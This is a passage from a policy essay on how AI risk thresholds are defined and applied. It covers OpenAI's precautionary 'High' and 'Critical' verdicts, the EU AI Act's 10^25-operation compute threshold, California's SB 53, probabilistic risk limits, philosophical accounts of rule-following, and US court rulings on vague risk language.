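| February 5, 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | Cannot rule out, so treat as reached |
| August 7, 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Cannot rule out |
| September 1, 2026 | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | Reached |
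| September 3, 2026 | Astra | High, biology | Treat as reached |
| September 3, 2026 | Astra | High, self-improvement | Not reached |

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* reports that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but turned on the safeguards for High models as a precaution. A month later, OpenAI took the same approach with the reasoning model in GPT-5.

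OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the February 2026 cybersecurity decision more fully. The company looked at past cyberattacks that had done severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

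OpenAI described passing the tests as "necessary but not sufficient" for a model to be High, because they lacked features of real attacks, such as defenders who might notice an intruder. A model that failed any of the tests had therefore not reached High. If a model passed them all, OpenAI could not rule out High, but it needed some other kind of evidence to declare that the model had reached it.

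The passing score can also matter a great deal. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because it was not consistent enough. The two models scored 87% and 90% on OpenAI's consistency test. Each model had three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the scores differed by about three successful attempts out of 102.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not yet classify Astra as Critical, but it responded to the possibility by tightening security and planning tests by government agencies and outside organisations.

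Twenty-five days later, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical. One piece of evidence was a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model receives descriptions of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code and tries to turn them into working attacks. OpenAI gave the score little weight because Astra might have seen some of the flaws in its training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a case in which Astra failed to build an attack from the flaw it had received, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that one.

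OpenAI therefore built a newer version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The company's security experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, without giving it any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

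The security company Irregular, an outside tester, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while the previous model solved 34. Some of Astra's attacks worked on browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a "fully hardened" target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened" critical systems. OpenAI's own tests show that Astra could do this to at least two systems that the company counts as hardened, though Irregular apparently used a stricter notion of hardening. The finding still seems reasonable, since a model that can break into a current browser unaided in under two days is very dangerous whether or not the browser counts as hardened. The remaining doubt is mostly about how many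 systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" system must be, which further tests of Astra would not resolve.

OpenAI released the model on September 3, with the safeguards summarised in its *Safety overview* (2026). Fourteen months after releasing ChatGPT agent, OpenAI was still treating its models as High in biology only as a precaution. Astra passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those three might be saturated. It added that further wet-lab studies might change its conclusion.

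One of the three passes depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, where the threshold was 80%, Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly. It also refused many questions, as OpenAI had trained it to do. OpenAI counts refusals as correct in case the model could have answered correctly, and this raised the score to 90%. This makes sense for a company trying to rule out a danger, but a company trying to prove one could count only the answers it had seen, and would have recorded two passes out of four.

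### Does precaution empty the label?

Defenders of precautionary verdicts emphasise the danger of waiting for proof. Boaz Barak of OpenAI acknowledged that nobody could say for sure whether ChatGPT agent would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but he thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended OpenAI's precautionary decision to other developers as a best practice.

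Suppose ten models each have a 20% chance of being able to guide a novice to a weapon. A company that waits for proof releases all ten without extra safeguards, though on average two of them have the ability. If it adds safeguards to all ten as a precaution, on average eight will have them unnecessarily. That is a small burden if a weapon could kill thousands of people, especially as Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 "at reasonable costs".

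Declaring other levels can place a heavier burden on a company. A Critical rating could halt development under OpenAI's framework, and Anthropic has said that a single company may be unable to implement the protections Anthropic once envisaged for its highest levels. These burdens give a company a strong reason to decide that it can rule the level out. Safeguards also hinder honest users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including the defense of computer systems.

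Supporters of precaution can answer that the evidence required should depend on how much safeguards cost relative to the harm they would prevent. If safeguards cost a hundredth as much as the harm, a 1% chance of harm is enough to justify them, and if they cost half as much, the chance has to be 50%. This is a good answer, but the company then has to say roughly what chance it requires at each level, which "cannot rule out" doesn't specify.

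The other complaint is that precautionary verdicts make the label uninformative. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty gave it "a weak external case". If an official had asked whether an ASL-3 model was really dangerous, Anthropic would have had to say it didn't know. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* similarly cautions that "High" is "a conservative deployment posture". And OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Astra the same label in biology, so nobody can tell from the label whether Astra is more dangerous than the other two.

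Releasing a model with safeguards may not show whether it could help someone make a weapon. If nobody makes one with its help, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been able to help.

A label arguably loses information only when a company publishes it without the verdict behind it. "Cannot rule out" is informative when it means that a model has passed three tests and no earlier model had passed all three. OpenAI's announcements about Astra also show that a company can act on a doubt without presenting it as a finding. Readers of its August 7 and September 1 statements could see that the evidence had grown stronger in between.

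That reply is convincing as long as companies keep the two verdicts apart in writing, which they don't always do. The Astra system card's section on dangerous capabilities begins by stating that OpenAI "determined that Astra reaches" Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, as if the two findings were alike. It explains only further down that the biology verdict is a precaution. A reader who stopped at the opening would think OpenAI had shown that Astra can help a novice make a biological weapon.

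## Thresholds stated as numbers

Company levels such as "High" depend on someone's judgment of what a model can do, and outsiders can easily misread that judgment. Lawmakers have tried to avoid this problem by basing duties on numbers that a company can calculate from its own records. The housing office could likewise require an outside audit of any program that processes more than 10,000 applications a year.

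That rule contains no vague adjective, but officials still have to agree how to count applications, for example whether a family that corrects and resubmits its form has made one application or two. They may also disagree about the cut-off, since 10,000 is as arbitrary as 12,000. And the number of applications is only loosely related to the harm. A program that wrongly refuses 0.1% of 20,000 applicants a year harms 20 households, and one that wrongly refuses 2% of 5,000 harms 100, but only the first needs an audit.

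### The EU's presumption

The EU AI Act's threshold for the most powerful general-purpose models is 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are individual steps of arithmetic, such as multiplications, performed during training. The law presumes that a model trained with more than this has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still lists this figure.

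A model with such capabilities counts as a general-purpose model "with systemic risk". Its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

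Two definitions connect the number to risk. In the text the European Commission publishes, a systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is therefore a proxy for capability, and capability relative to the most advanced models is a proxy for risk.

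The European Commission confirms in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that it expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. The guidelines do not specify how many models qualify. The provider of the second-best model could argue that its model falls outside the category if only the best one qualifies, but few providers could argue this if the best fifty do.

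Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, and it is presumed to have them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider of a model above that threshold has to show that the model lacks those capabilities. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold, but it has to justify the decision using criteria such as the model's autonomy and number of users.

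A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can include evidence against the presumption that the model poses systemic risks, such as benchmark results, but its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Safeguards don't rebut the presumption, because the Commission considers that a well-protected model still poses systemic risks. OpenAI similarly separated capabilities from safeguards when it rewrote its framework.

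The guidelines assess whether a model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. If the model falls behind two years later, its provider has no obvious way to argue the point again, but a provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months. That difference is hard to justify if the category depends on a comparison with the most advanced models, which keep changing.

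The guidelines use a smaller number, 10^23 operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech exceeds this number, but it isn't general-purpose under the written definition, because it can't competently perform a wide range of tasks.

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about general-purpose models rather than as a quantifiable category. This criticism is fair, since neither "significant impact" nor "at scale" comes with a figure. Carey also objects that the all-or-nothing classification abandons the principle that duties should be proportionate to risk. This objection is weaker because, although every model in the category has the same label, the guidelines expect a provider's measures to be proportionate to the risks of its particular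 model.

### Working out the compute

Providers can estimate compute from a model's design. The guidelines give a formula for some large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) used in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

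For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

A model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations is at 3.6 times the EU threshold of 10^25. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data, about 15 trillion tokens, would use 6.3 × 10^24 operations, 37% below the threshold. It would need about 24 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

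The number of parameters can be misleading by itself. In the Commission's examples, a model with 600 million parameters took more compute to train than one with 3.8 billion, because its developer used eleven times as much text.

The formula is for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the model with 400 billion parameters used 40 billion per token, the right estimate would be about 3.6 × 10^24, well below the threshold. Someone who knew only the advertised size would wrongly place the model above it.

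The other method in the guidelines multiplies the number of chips by the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Suppose 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, run for 90 days. At 40% of peak speed they perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, and at 30% about 2.3 × 10^25.

Providers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 9 × 10^24 could therefore stand for a true total as high as 1.17 × 10^25. In practice, estimates from about 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 leave it uncertain which side of the 10^25 threshold a model is on. This range is still far narrower than the borderline region of "high-risk", and more careful record-keeping can shrink it.

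### What counts towards the total

Raman, Madkour and colleagues observed in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (February 2025) that no standardised methods existed for measuring compute. The Commission's guidelines, published that July, set some rules for the EU. Under these rules, providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

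| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| The provider's own later training of the model | Yes |
| Generating training data that stays private, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating training data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model that this one learns to imitate | No |
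| Tests, and experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Suppose the provider of the 70-billion-parameter model uses 2 × 10^24 operations for further training and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private training data. The total rises from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.03 × 10^25, and the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. If the provider had made that data publicly accessible, it could have left out the operations used to generate the data and reported 8.3 × 10^24 for the same model. The Commission makes this exception because public synthetic data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data, but a provider near the threshold could exploit the exception.

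The exception for parent models matters more. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large parent model, a technique called distillation. The small model can inherit much of the parent's ability, but its compute total excludes the compute used to train the parent. Compute is therefore a poorer guide to ability for distilled models than for models trained from scratch.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change to its generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. The guidelines again use a number as an indication, and the company normally becomes the provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could modify that model with 1.1 × 10^25 operations without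 becoming a provider, even though training a new model with that much compute would create a presumption of high-impact capabilities.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* defends the one-third rule as a way to spare the vast majority of developers who build on existing models. But if each developer compares its work with the version it received, three companies could each add 30% to a model's compute in turn, more than doubling the total (1.3^3 ≈ 2.2), without any of them crossing the one-third threshold. The guidelines refer to "the original model", which could mean the version each company received or the first model in the chain.

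### A fixed number and better methods

Even with perfect measurement, the same number of operations can produce a more capable model as training methods improve. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which, each year, the compute needed to reach a given ability halves and the compute used to train the leading model quadruples.

| Year | Compute for an ability that took 10^25 in 2023 | Compute behind the leading model | EU threshold as a share of the leader's compute |
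|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 1/2 |
| 2024 | 5 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^25 | 1/8 |
| 2025 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1/32 |
| 2026 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1/128 |

By 2026, a developer needs only an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations to match what a model trained at the threshold could do in 2023. If that ability was dangerous in 2023 and society's defences haven't improved, the EU would have to lower the threshold to keep catching models that have it. But a model trained with 10^25 operations now uses less than 1% of the leading model's training compute, so it probably isn't among the most advanced. To track the leading models, the EU would have to raise the threshold.

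The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives the legislators' reasons, mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as grounds for adjustment. These can justify opposite changes. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware doesn't change how many operations a training run needs, but it makes them cheaper, so more companies exceed the threshold. That is a reason to raise it if the law is meant only for the leading companies.

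The definition of high-impact capabilities is a reason to raise the number, because it compares models with the most advanced ones. Like the housing office's standard of twice the mean harm, it would still cover only the few leading models even if every model became ten times as dangerous.

Governments have argued mostly about cost. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note made reviewing the compute threshold one of the Commission's priorities for 2026 but gave the criteria for systemic risk lower priority. That order seems backwards,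 because nobody can say whether 10^25 is too high or too low without first deciding what the threshold is supposed to identify.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

### California's numbers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. The example model with 400 billion parameters is therefore above the EU threshold but below California's. Developers can't rebut California's threshold because it is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it performs worse than expected.

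California's SB 53 also sets numerical thresholds for harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises a "catastrophic risk" under the law as one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The statute counts serious injuries as well as deaths, and the harm must come from a single incident.

These figures specify how severe a harm must be, but not how probable. The statute requires a "foreseeable and material" risk, and people may disagree about whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 60 people is material. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes some very large harms. A model could contribute to 100 separate incidents with 40 deaths each, or 4,000 deaths in total, without meeting the definition. The EU's definition of systemic risk could cover such a pattern, but it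 doesn't set a number of deaths.

### Limits on risk itself

A legislature could avoid using a proxy by limiting the probability of a stated harm. Koessler and colleagues give the general form of such a rule, under which a system must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage. The UK's nuclear regulator uses two limits. It treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Between the two limits, operators have to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which still requires a judgment about what is reasonable.

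A probability threshold also needs to specify whether it applies to each model or to the whole industry. Suppose a government allows each AI model a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of contributing to an incident that kills more than 50 people. If 200 models are in use and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one such incident is about 2% a year and 18% over a decade. To limit the total risk, the government would have to tighten each model's limit whenever a new model came out, or set one limit for the whole industry and decide how to divide it.

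Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for uncertainty in the estimates. If an estimate could be too low by a factor of ten, for example, a regulator who wants the risk to be at most 1 in 10,000 might require an estimate below 1 in 100,000. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. This advice is sensible when the likely error is known, but the size of the error is often as uncertain as the risk.

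Koessler and colleagues proposed a more indirect use of risk thresholds in 2024. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then use a risk model, which describes how a hazard leads to harm, to work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level. Those capabilities would become the thresholds for everyday decisions. The company could then test for a capability without estimating the yearly probability of a disaster each time, but the reliability of the thresholds would depend on the quality of the risk model.

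### What the risk models lack

In a paper based partly on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which modellers break a scenario down into the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm from each success. Suppose criminals attempt a certain cyberattack 200 times a year, 1% of attempts succeed without AI, 1.5% succeed with it, and each success does $10 million of damage. The AI then raises the expected damage from $20 million to $30 million a year. The result depends on the figures modellers use, and experts often have to guess how a benchmark score changes the chance of success.

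The modellers also have to decide how the steps of an attack are related. Suppose an attack has four steps, and an AI model has a 10% chance of being able to help enough with each one. The probability that it can help enough with all four is 1 in 10,000 if the chances are independent, but 1 in 10 if a single underlying skill determines all four. Most current risk models assume independence, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Estimating these relationships takes more data than anyone has, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form forty-five.

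Modellers can also study only some of the ways in which AI might cause a disaster, so their totals tend to be lower bounds. They can use a lower bound to show that a system is over a risk limit, because adding scenarios can only increase the total, but not to show that a system is under the limit. If the modelled scenarios add up to half the permitted risk, the missing ones may still bring the total above the limit.

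The workshop's hardest problem was validating AI risk models. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the disasters that AI risk models are meant to predict haven't happened. Waiting for enough data is unattractive, and even a long period without a disaster would prove little. If 200 AI models ran for five years without a catastrophic incident, that record would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a yearly risk of 3 in 1,000 per model, which is thirty times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example.

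Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model with controlled trials, such as studies of how much AI helps novice hackers. But these trials need a baseline, and data on attacks carried out without AI are becoming harder to find as criminals use it routinely. They also recommend recording the assumptions behind each parameter, so that people can see which assumptions a new attack or a stronger AI has made obsolete.

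Some workshop participants were interested in replacing scarce human experts with language models. The models' estimates sometimes match the experts', but the replacement would use AI systems to assess the dangers of similar systems, and a shared blind spot could affect both a system and its assessment.

Comparing several risk models may be more useful. If their estimates of the total damage differ but they all rank one safeguard as preventing more of it than another, a company can choose the better safeguard. The ranking doesn't help a regulator enforce a limit on risk, because a limit depends on the total. So risk models may improve decisions long before they are accurate enough to replace a compute threshold.

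### The case for a crude number

The main advantage of compute is that a provider can estimate it before training starts. Capability tests need an at least partly trained model, and risk estimates also need facts about criminals and defences that a developer may not have. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter to select models for closer examination, and capability as the main trigger for safeguards. The Commission likewise calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but values it as a single number that is fairly easy to estimate.

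A number also shortens some disputes. A provider that has used 3.6 × 10^25 operations must notify the Commission even if it thinks its model is only moderately powerful. It can argue that point only in the notification, with evidence. Officials who want to relax the threshold have to publish a new figure, whereas reviewers can relax their reading of "meaningful" without anyone noticing.

The argument against a numerical threshold is that it can stop reflecting the danger even when people follow it faithfully. Distillation and better algorithms make models trained with less compute more dangerous, and a provider can design its training to stay just below the threshold. Benchmarks could supplement compute, but they have their own defects, such as test questions that leak into training data.

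How much this matters depends on what happens to the models below the threshold. Suppose there are 1,000 general-purpose models, of which 15 are dangerous. If 50 models exceed the threshold, including 10 of the dangerous ones, the threshold is a very good filter, because regulators can find two-thirds of the dangerous models by examining 5% of all models. But if better methods later make 40 of the models dangerous, 30 of them below the threshold, the same filter misses three-quarters of the dangerous models. The Commission can designate those 30 individually, but it first has to find them among the 950 models whose providers didn't have to notify it.

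## How far a written rule settles its own application

The EU's compute threshold is about as exact as a legal definition can be, yet the Commission still had to decide which operations count towards it. People nevertheless tend to assume that writing a definition down fixes what it covers. Spelled out, their reasoning is roughly this:

1. The text is the same at both reviews.
2. If the text is the same, its meaning is the same.
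3. Given the facts about a system, the meaning determines whether the definition applies to it.
4. Therefore, two panels that follow the text and have the same facts will give a system the same verdict.

Anyone can check line 1 by comparing the documents. Line 2 is false for phrases such as "today's most advanced models", but a drafter can fix them by adding a date. Line 3 is harder to defend.

### Cases nobody imagined

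The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that most empirical concepts have what he called open texture. People use the word "cat" without trouble, but if an animal that looked like a cat grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, nothing in the word's past use would determine whether it was still a cat. According to Margalit's summary of the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can settle how a term applies in every possible situation, because nobody can imagine them all.

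Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already disagree about whether some actual piles of sand are heaps. "Cat" has open texture because, even if no cases are disputed now, some could arise later. A drafter can reduce vagueness by writing a more accurate rule, but the words of the new rule also have open texture.

Suppose the housing office stops relying on the word "high" and defines a high-risk program as one that wrongly refuses at least four households a year. In 2027, a vendor supplies a chatbot that never refuses anyone. It mistakenly tells ten eligible households that they have little chance, and they give up. The drafters had seen only programs that answered yes or no, so they had no view on whether discouraging a household amounts to refusing it. The office could amend the rule to cover discouragement, but the next program might keep applications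 open for years without deciding them.

This makes line 3 false for new kinds of system, but it is less of a problem for line 4, because line 4 is about judging the same system twice. A program that answers yes or no is no more unusual at its second review than at its first. However, if the office decides that discouragement counts as refusal, it may have to reconsider older programs whose letters also discourage people.

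### The core and the margin

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed the term "open texture" in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car. Hart held that general words have a core of settled cases, in which applying them seems automatic, and a margin in which officials have to choose. He thought the margin was useful, because drafters who tried to settle every case in advance would be deciding questions they did not yet understand.

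Hart's view replaces line 3 with a weaker claim, that the meaning settles the clear cases. That is enough to support line 4 for any system in the core. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, objected that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. If veterans want to mount a working army truck in the park as a memorial, the truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but keeping it out may not benefit the park's visitors. Fuller's example shows that officials sometimes have a good reason to depart from a rule's plain meaning, though most cars driven into parks don't give them one. It doesn't show that the plain meaning is unclear.

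The reply that most cases are clear is therefore a good one, but the proportion of clear cases can change. Lanius, in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*, distinguishes possible borderline cases from actual ones. Almost every word has indefinitely many possible borderline cases, but a lawmaker can hope to make actual ones rare. If 5 of 100 programs are borderline when a rule takes effect, the rule works well. But vendors who want to avoid an audit have a reason to design programs that fall just outside the cases the rule clearly covers, and a few years later 30 of 100 may be borderline under the same text.

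### What following a rule consists in

Open texture and Hart's margin don't affect the clear cases, but a problem Ludwig Wittgenstein raised in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) seems to. A teacher trains a pupil to keep adding two, and the pupil writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000. He then continues with 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists he is going on in the same way. The teacher can't refute him by pointing to the examples, since they all stopped before 1,000. If she adds an explanation, he can misunderstand that as well.

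Saul Kripke sharpened the problem in 1982. Suppose someone has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. The person's past answers fit both functions, so they don't determine whether 68 + 57 should be 125 or 5. The person's habits don't settle it either, because people habitually make mistakes, and a habit shows only how someone will answer, not how they should. Kripke's sceptic concludes that no fact about the person determines that they meant "plus" rather than "quus".

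The sceptic's problem isn't about vagueness, because "add two" has no borderline cases. If the sceptic is right, the problem applies as much to 10^25 operations as to "high-risk". For example, a new member of the housing panel could claim that "four households" had always meant four for flats but forty for hostel places. If the office had never reviewed a hostel program, every past verdict would fit that claim.

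Wittgenstein answered that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation, and that people show it in what they do. Pupils with similar training go on in the same way, and others correct them when they don't, so in practice the new panel member would persuade nobody. Kripke builds on this to reply that talk of following a rule makes sense because members of a community check their answers against each other's.

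But if a rule's application depends on shared practice as well as its text, it can shift when the practice does. Suppose every reviewer in the country gradually comes to read "refuse" more narrowly. If correctness were just whatever the community agreed on, none of them would be mistaken. Kripke warns against reading his account as such a definition, but critics doubt that it leaves any other way for a whole community to be mistaken. The sceptical problem gives no reason to expect reviewers to disagree about clear cases, but it does undermine the idea that unchanged wording is enough to keep their judgments consistent. The dot experiments are evidence that it sometimes isn't, since participants had the same word on the key throughout.

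### A clause that failed

American judges spent years trying to develop a shared way of applying one phrase about risk. Federal law normally punished a convicted criminal who possessed a gun with up to ten years in prison. The Armed Career Criminal Act of 1984 raised this to at least fifteen years for anyone with three earlier convictions for serious drug offences or violent felonies. Its definition of a violent felony included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any other crime involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury" to someone else.

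The Supreme Court applied those last words to four crimes in five years.

| Case | Crime | Covered? | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *James* (2007) | Attempted burglary | Yes | Is it about as risky as its closest relative on the list? |
| *Begay* (2008) | Drunk driving | No | Is it "purposeful, violent, and aggressive"? |
| *Chambers* (2009) | Failing to report to prison | No | What do the statistics show? |
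| *Sykes* (2011) | Fleeing the police in a vehicle | Yes | What does common sense suggest, with statistics as confirmation? |

The U.S. Supreme Court kept changing how it applied the clause, though the text stayed the same, until *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The justices had to decide whether Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun counted as a violent felony. Six of them instead held that the clause was unconstitutionally vague, because it neither gave people fair notice nor prevented arbitrary enforcement.

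Justice Scalia's majority opinion identified two uncertainties. One was how to estimate a crime's risk. Under the Court's earlier decisions, judges had to imagine how the "ordinary case" of the crime would unfold, rather than consider what the defendant had actually done. The clause gave them no way to choose between different versions of that case. In *James*, the majority had pictured a police officer spotting an armed burglar, or a homeowner giving chase, while the dissent had pictured someone shouting "Who's there?" from a window and the burglar running away.

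The other uncertainty was how much risk was enough. Judges had to interpret "serious" in light of the four listed crimes, whose own risks were unclear. Burglary, for example, could mean breaking into an occupied house at night or an empty one by day. In the terms of the degree analysis, nobody knew how to determine either the crime's risk, risk(x), or the standard it had to meet, s(c). Scalia accepted that either uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but held that the two together were not.

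The government had warned that dozens of other laws use phrases such as "substantial risk" and "grave risk". The majority replied that almost none of them attach the phrase to a confusing list of examples and, more importantly, that almost all of them apply it to what a particular person did on a particular occasion. A jury deciding whether a driver created a substantial risk can hear about the road, the weather and the speed.

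Justice Alito, the only dissenter, argued that the Court had created the problem itself, because the statute never mentioned an "ordinary case". He argued that the clause would work like the other laws if judges read "conduct" as what the defendant had actually done. He imagined one crime that injures someone in 10% of cases and another that does so in 90%. Under the Court's method, a very dangerous instance of the first might not count, while a harmless instance of the second would.

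He also argued that disagreement among judges does not prove a text has no usable meaning, because the cases that reach the Supreme Court are usually the disputed ones. In his view, a law is void for vagueness only if it is vague in all its applications, and attempted rape and attempted arson plainly involve a serious risk of injury. The majority cited in response a 1921 decision that struck down a ban on "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, even though a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would obviously be unreasonable. It rejected his reading of "conduct" partly because the statute counted convictions, and a court may have no record of what someone who pleaded guilty years ago had done.

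Alito's argument about method is the stronger of the two. "Serious potential risk" is no vaguer than "substantial risk", and judges could probably have applied it if they had been assessing real events. Three years after *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless relied on it in *Sessions v. Dimaya* to strike down a similar clause in deportation law.

Reviewers of general-purpose AI models often face the same problem as the judges in *James*, because their verdict on a model's risk depends on which use they picture as ordinary. For a chatbot, that might be summarising emails or whatever the most determined criminal does with it. The European Commission's test for adding a use to the high-risk list also resembles the clause in *James*, since it compares the new use with listed uses that vary in risk. But the Commission's decision doesn't lengthen anyone's prison sentence, and the Commission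 can spend months collecting evidence on actual systems.

### One in a thousand

In 1980, US Supreme Court justices attached numbers to a term for risk. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but the evidence of harm even at 10 parts per million was "sketchy at best", according to ELR's *Industrial Union Dep't, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst* (1980), a law reporter's summary. OSHA had reasoned that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could feasibly meet.

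The leading opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) rejected that reasoning. The law was meant to make workplaces safe, but Justice Stevens wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since few people would call driving a car unsafe. In his reading, a workplace is unsafe only if it poses a significant risk of harm to workers. A Washington Legal Foundation commentary (2020) explains that OSHA therefore had to find such a risk before it could issue a standard for a toxic substance.

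Stevens used two examples to illustrate "significant". If a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of causing a fatal cancer, the risk clearly would not be significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket", and left OSHA to decide in the first instance which risks were significant.

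The two figures differ by a factor of a million, but the first is the risk from one drink and the second is the risk from repeated exposure. Someone who has eight drinks a day for 45 years has about 131,000 drinks. At one in a billion each, the total risk is about 1 in 7,600, and one in a thousand is less than eight times that. Anyone using the illustrations as a scale would first have to decide whether to measure risk per drink or per lifetime.

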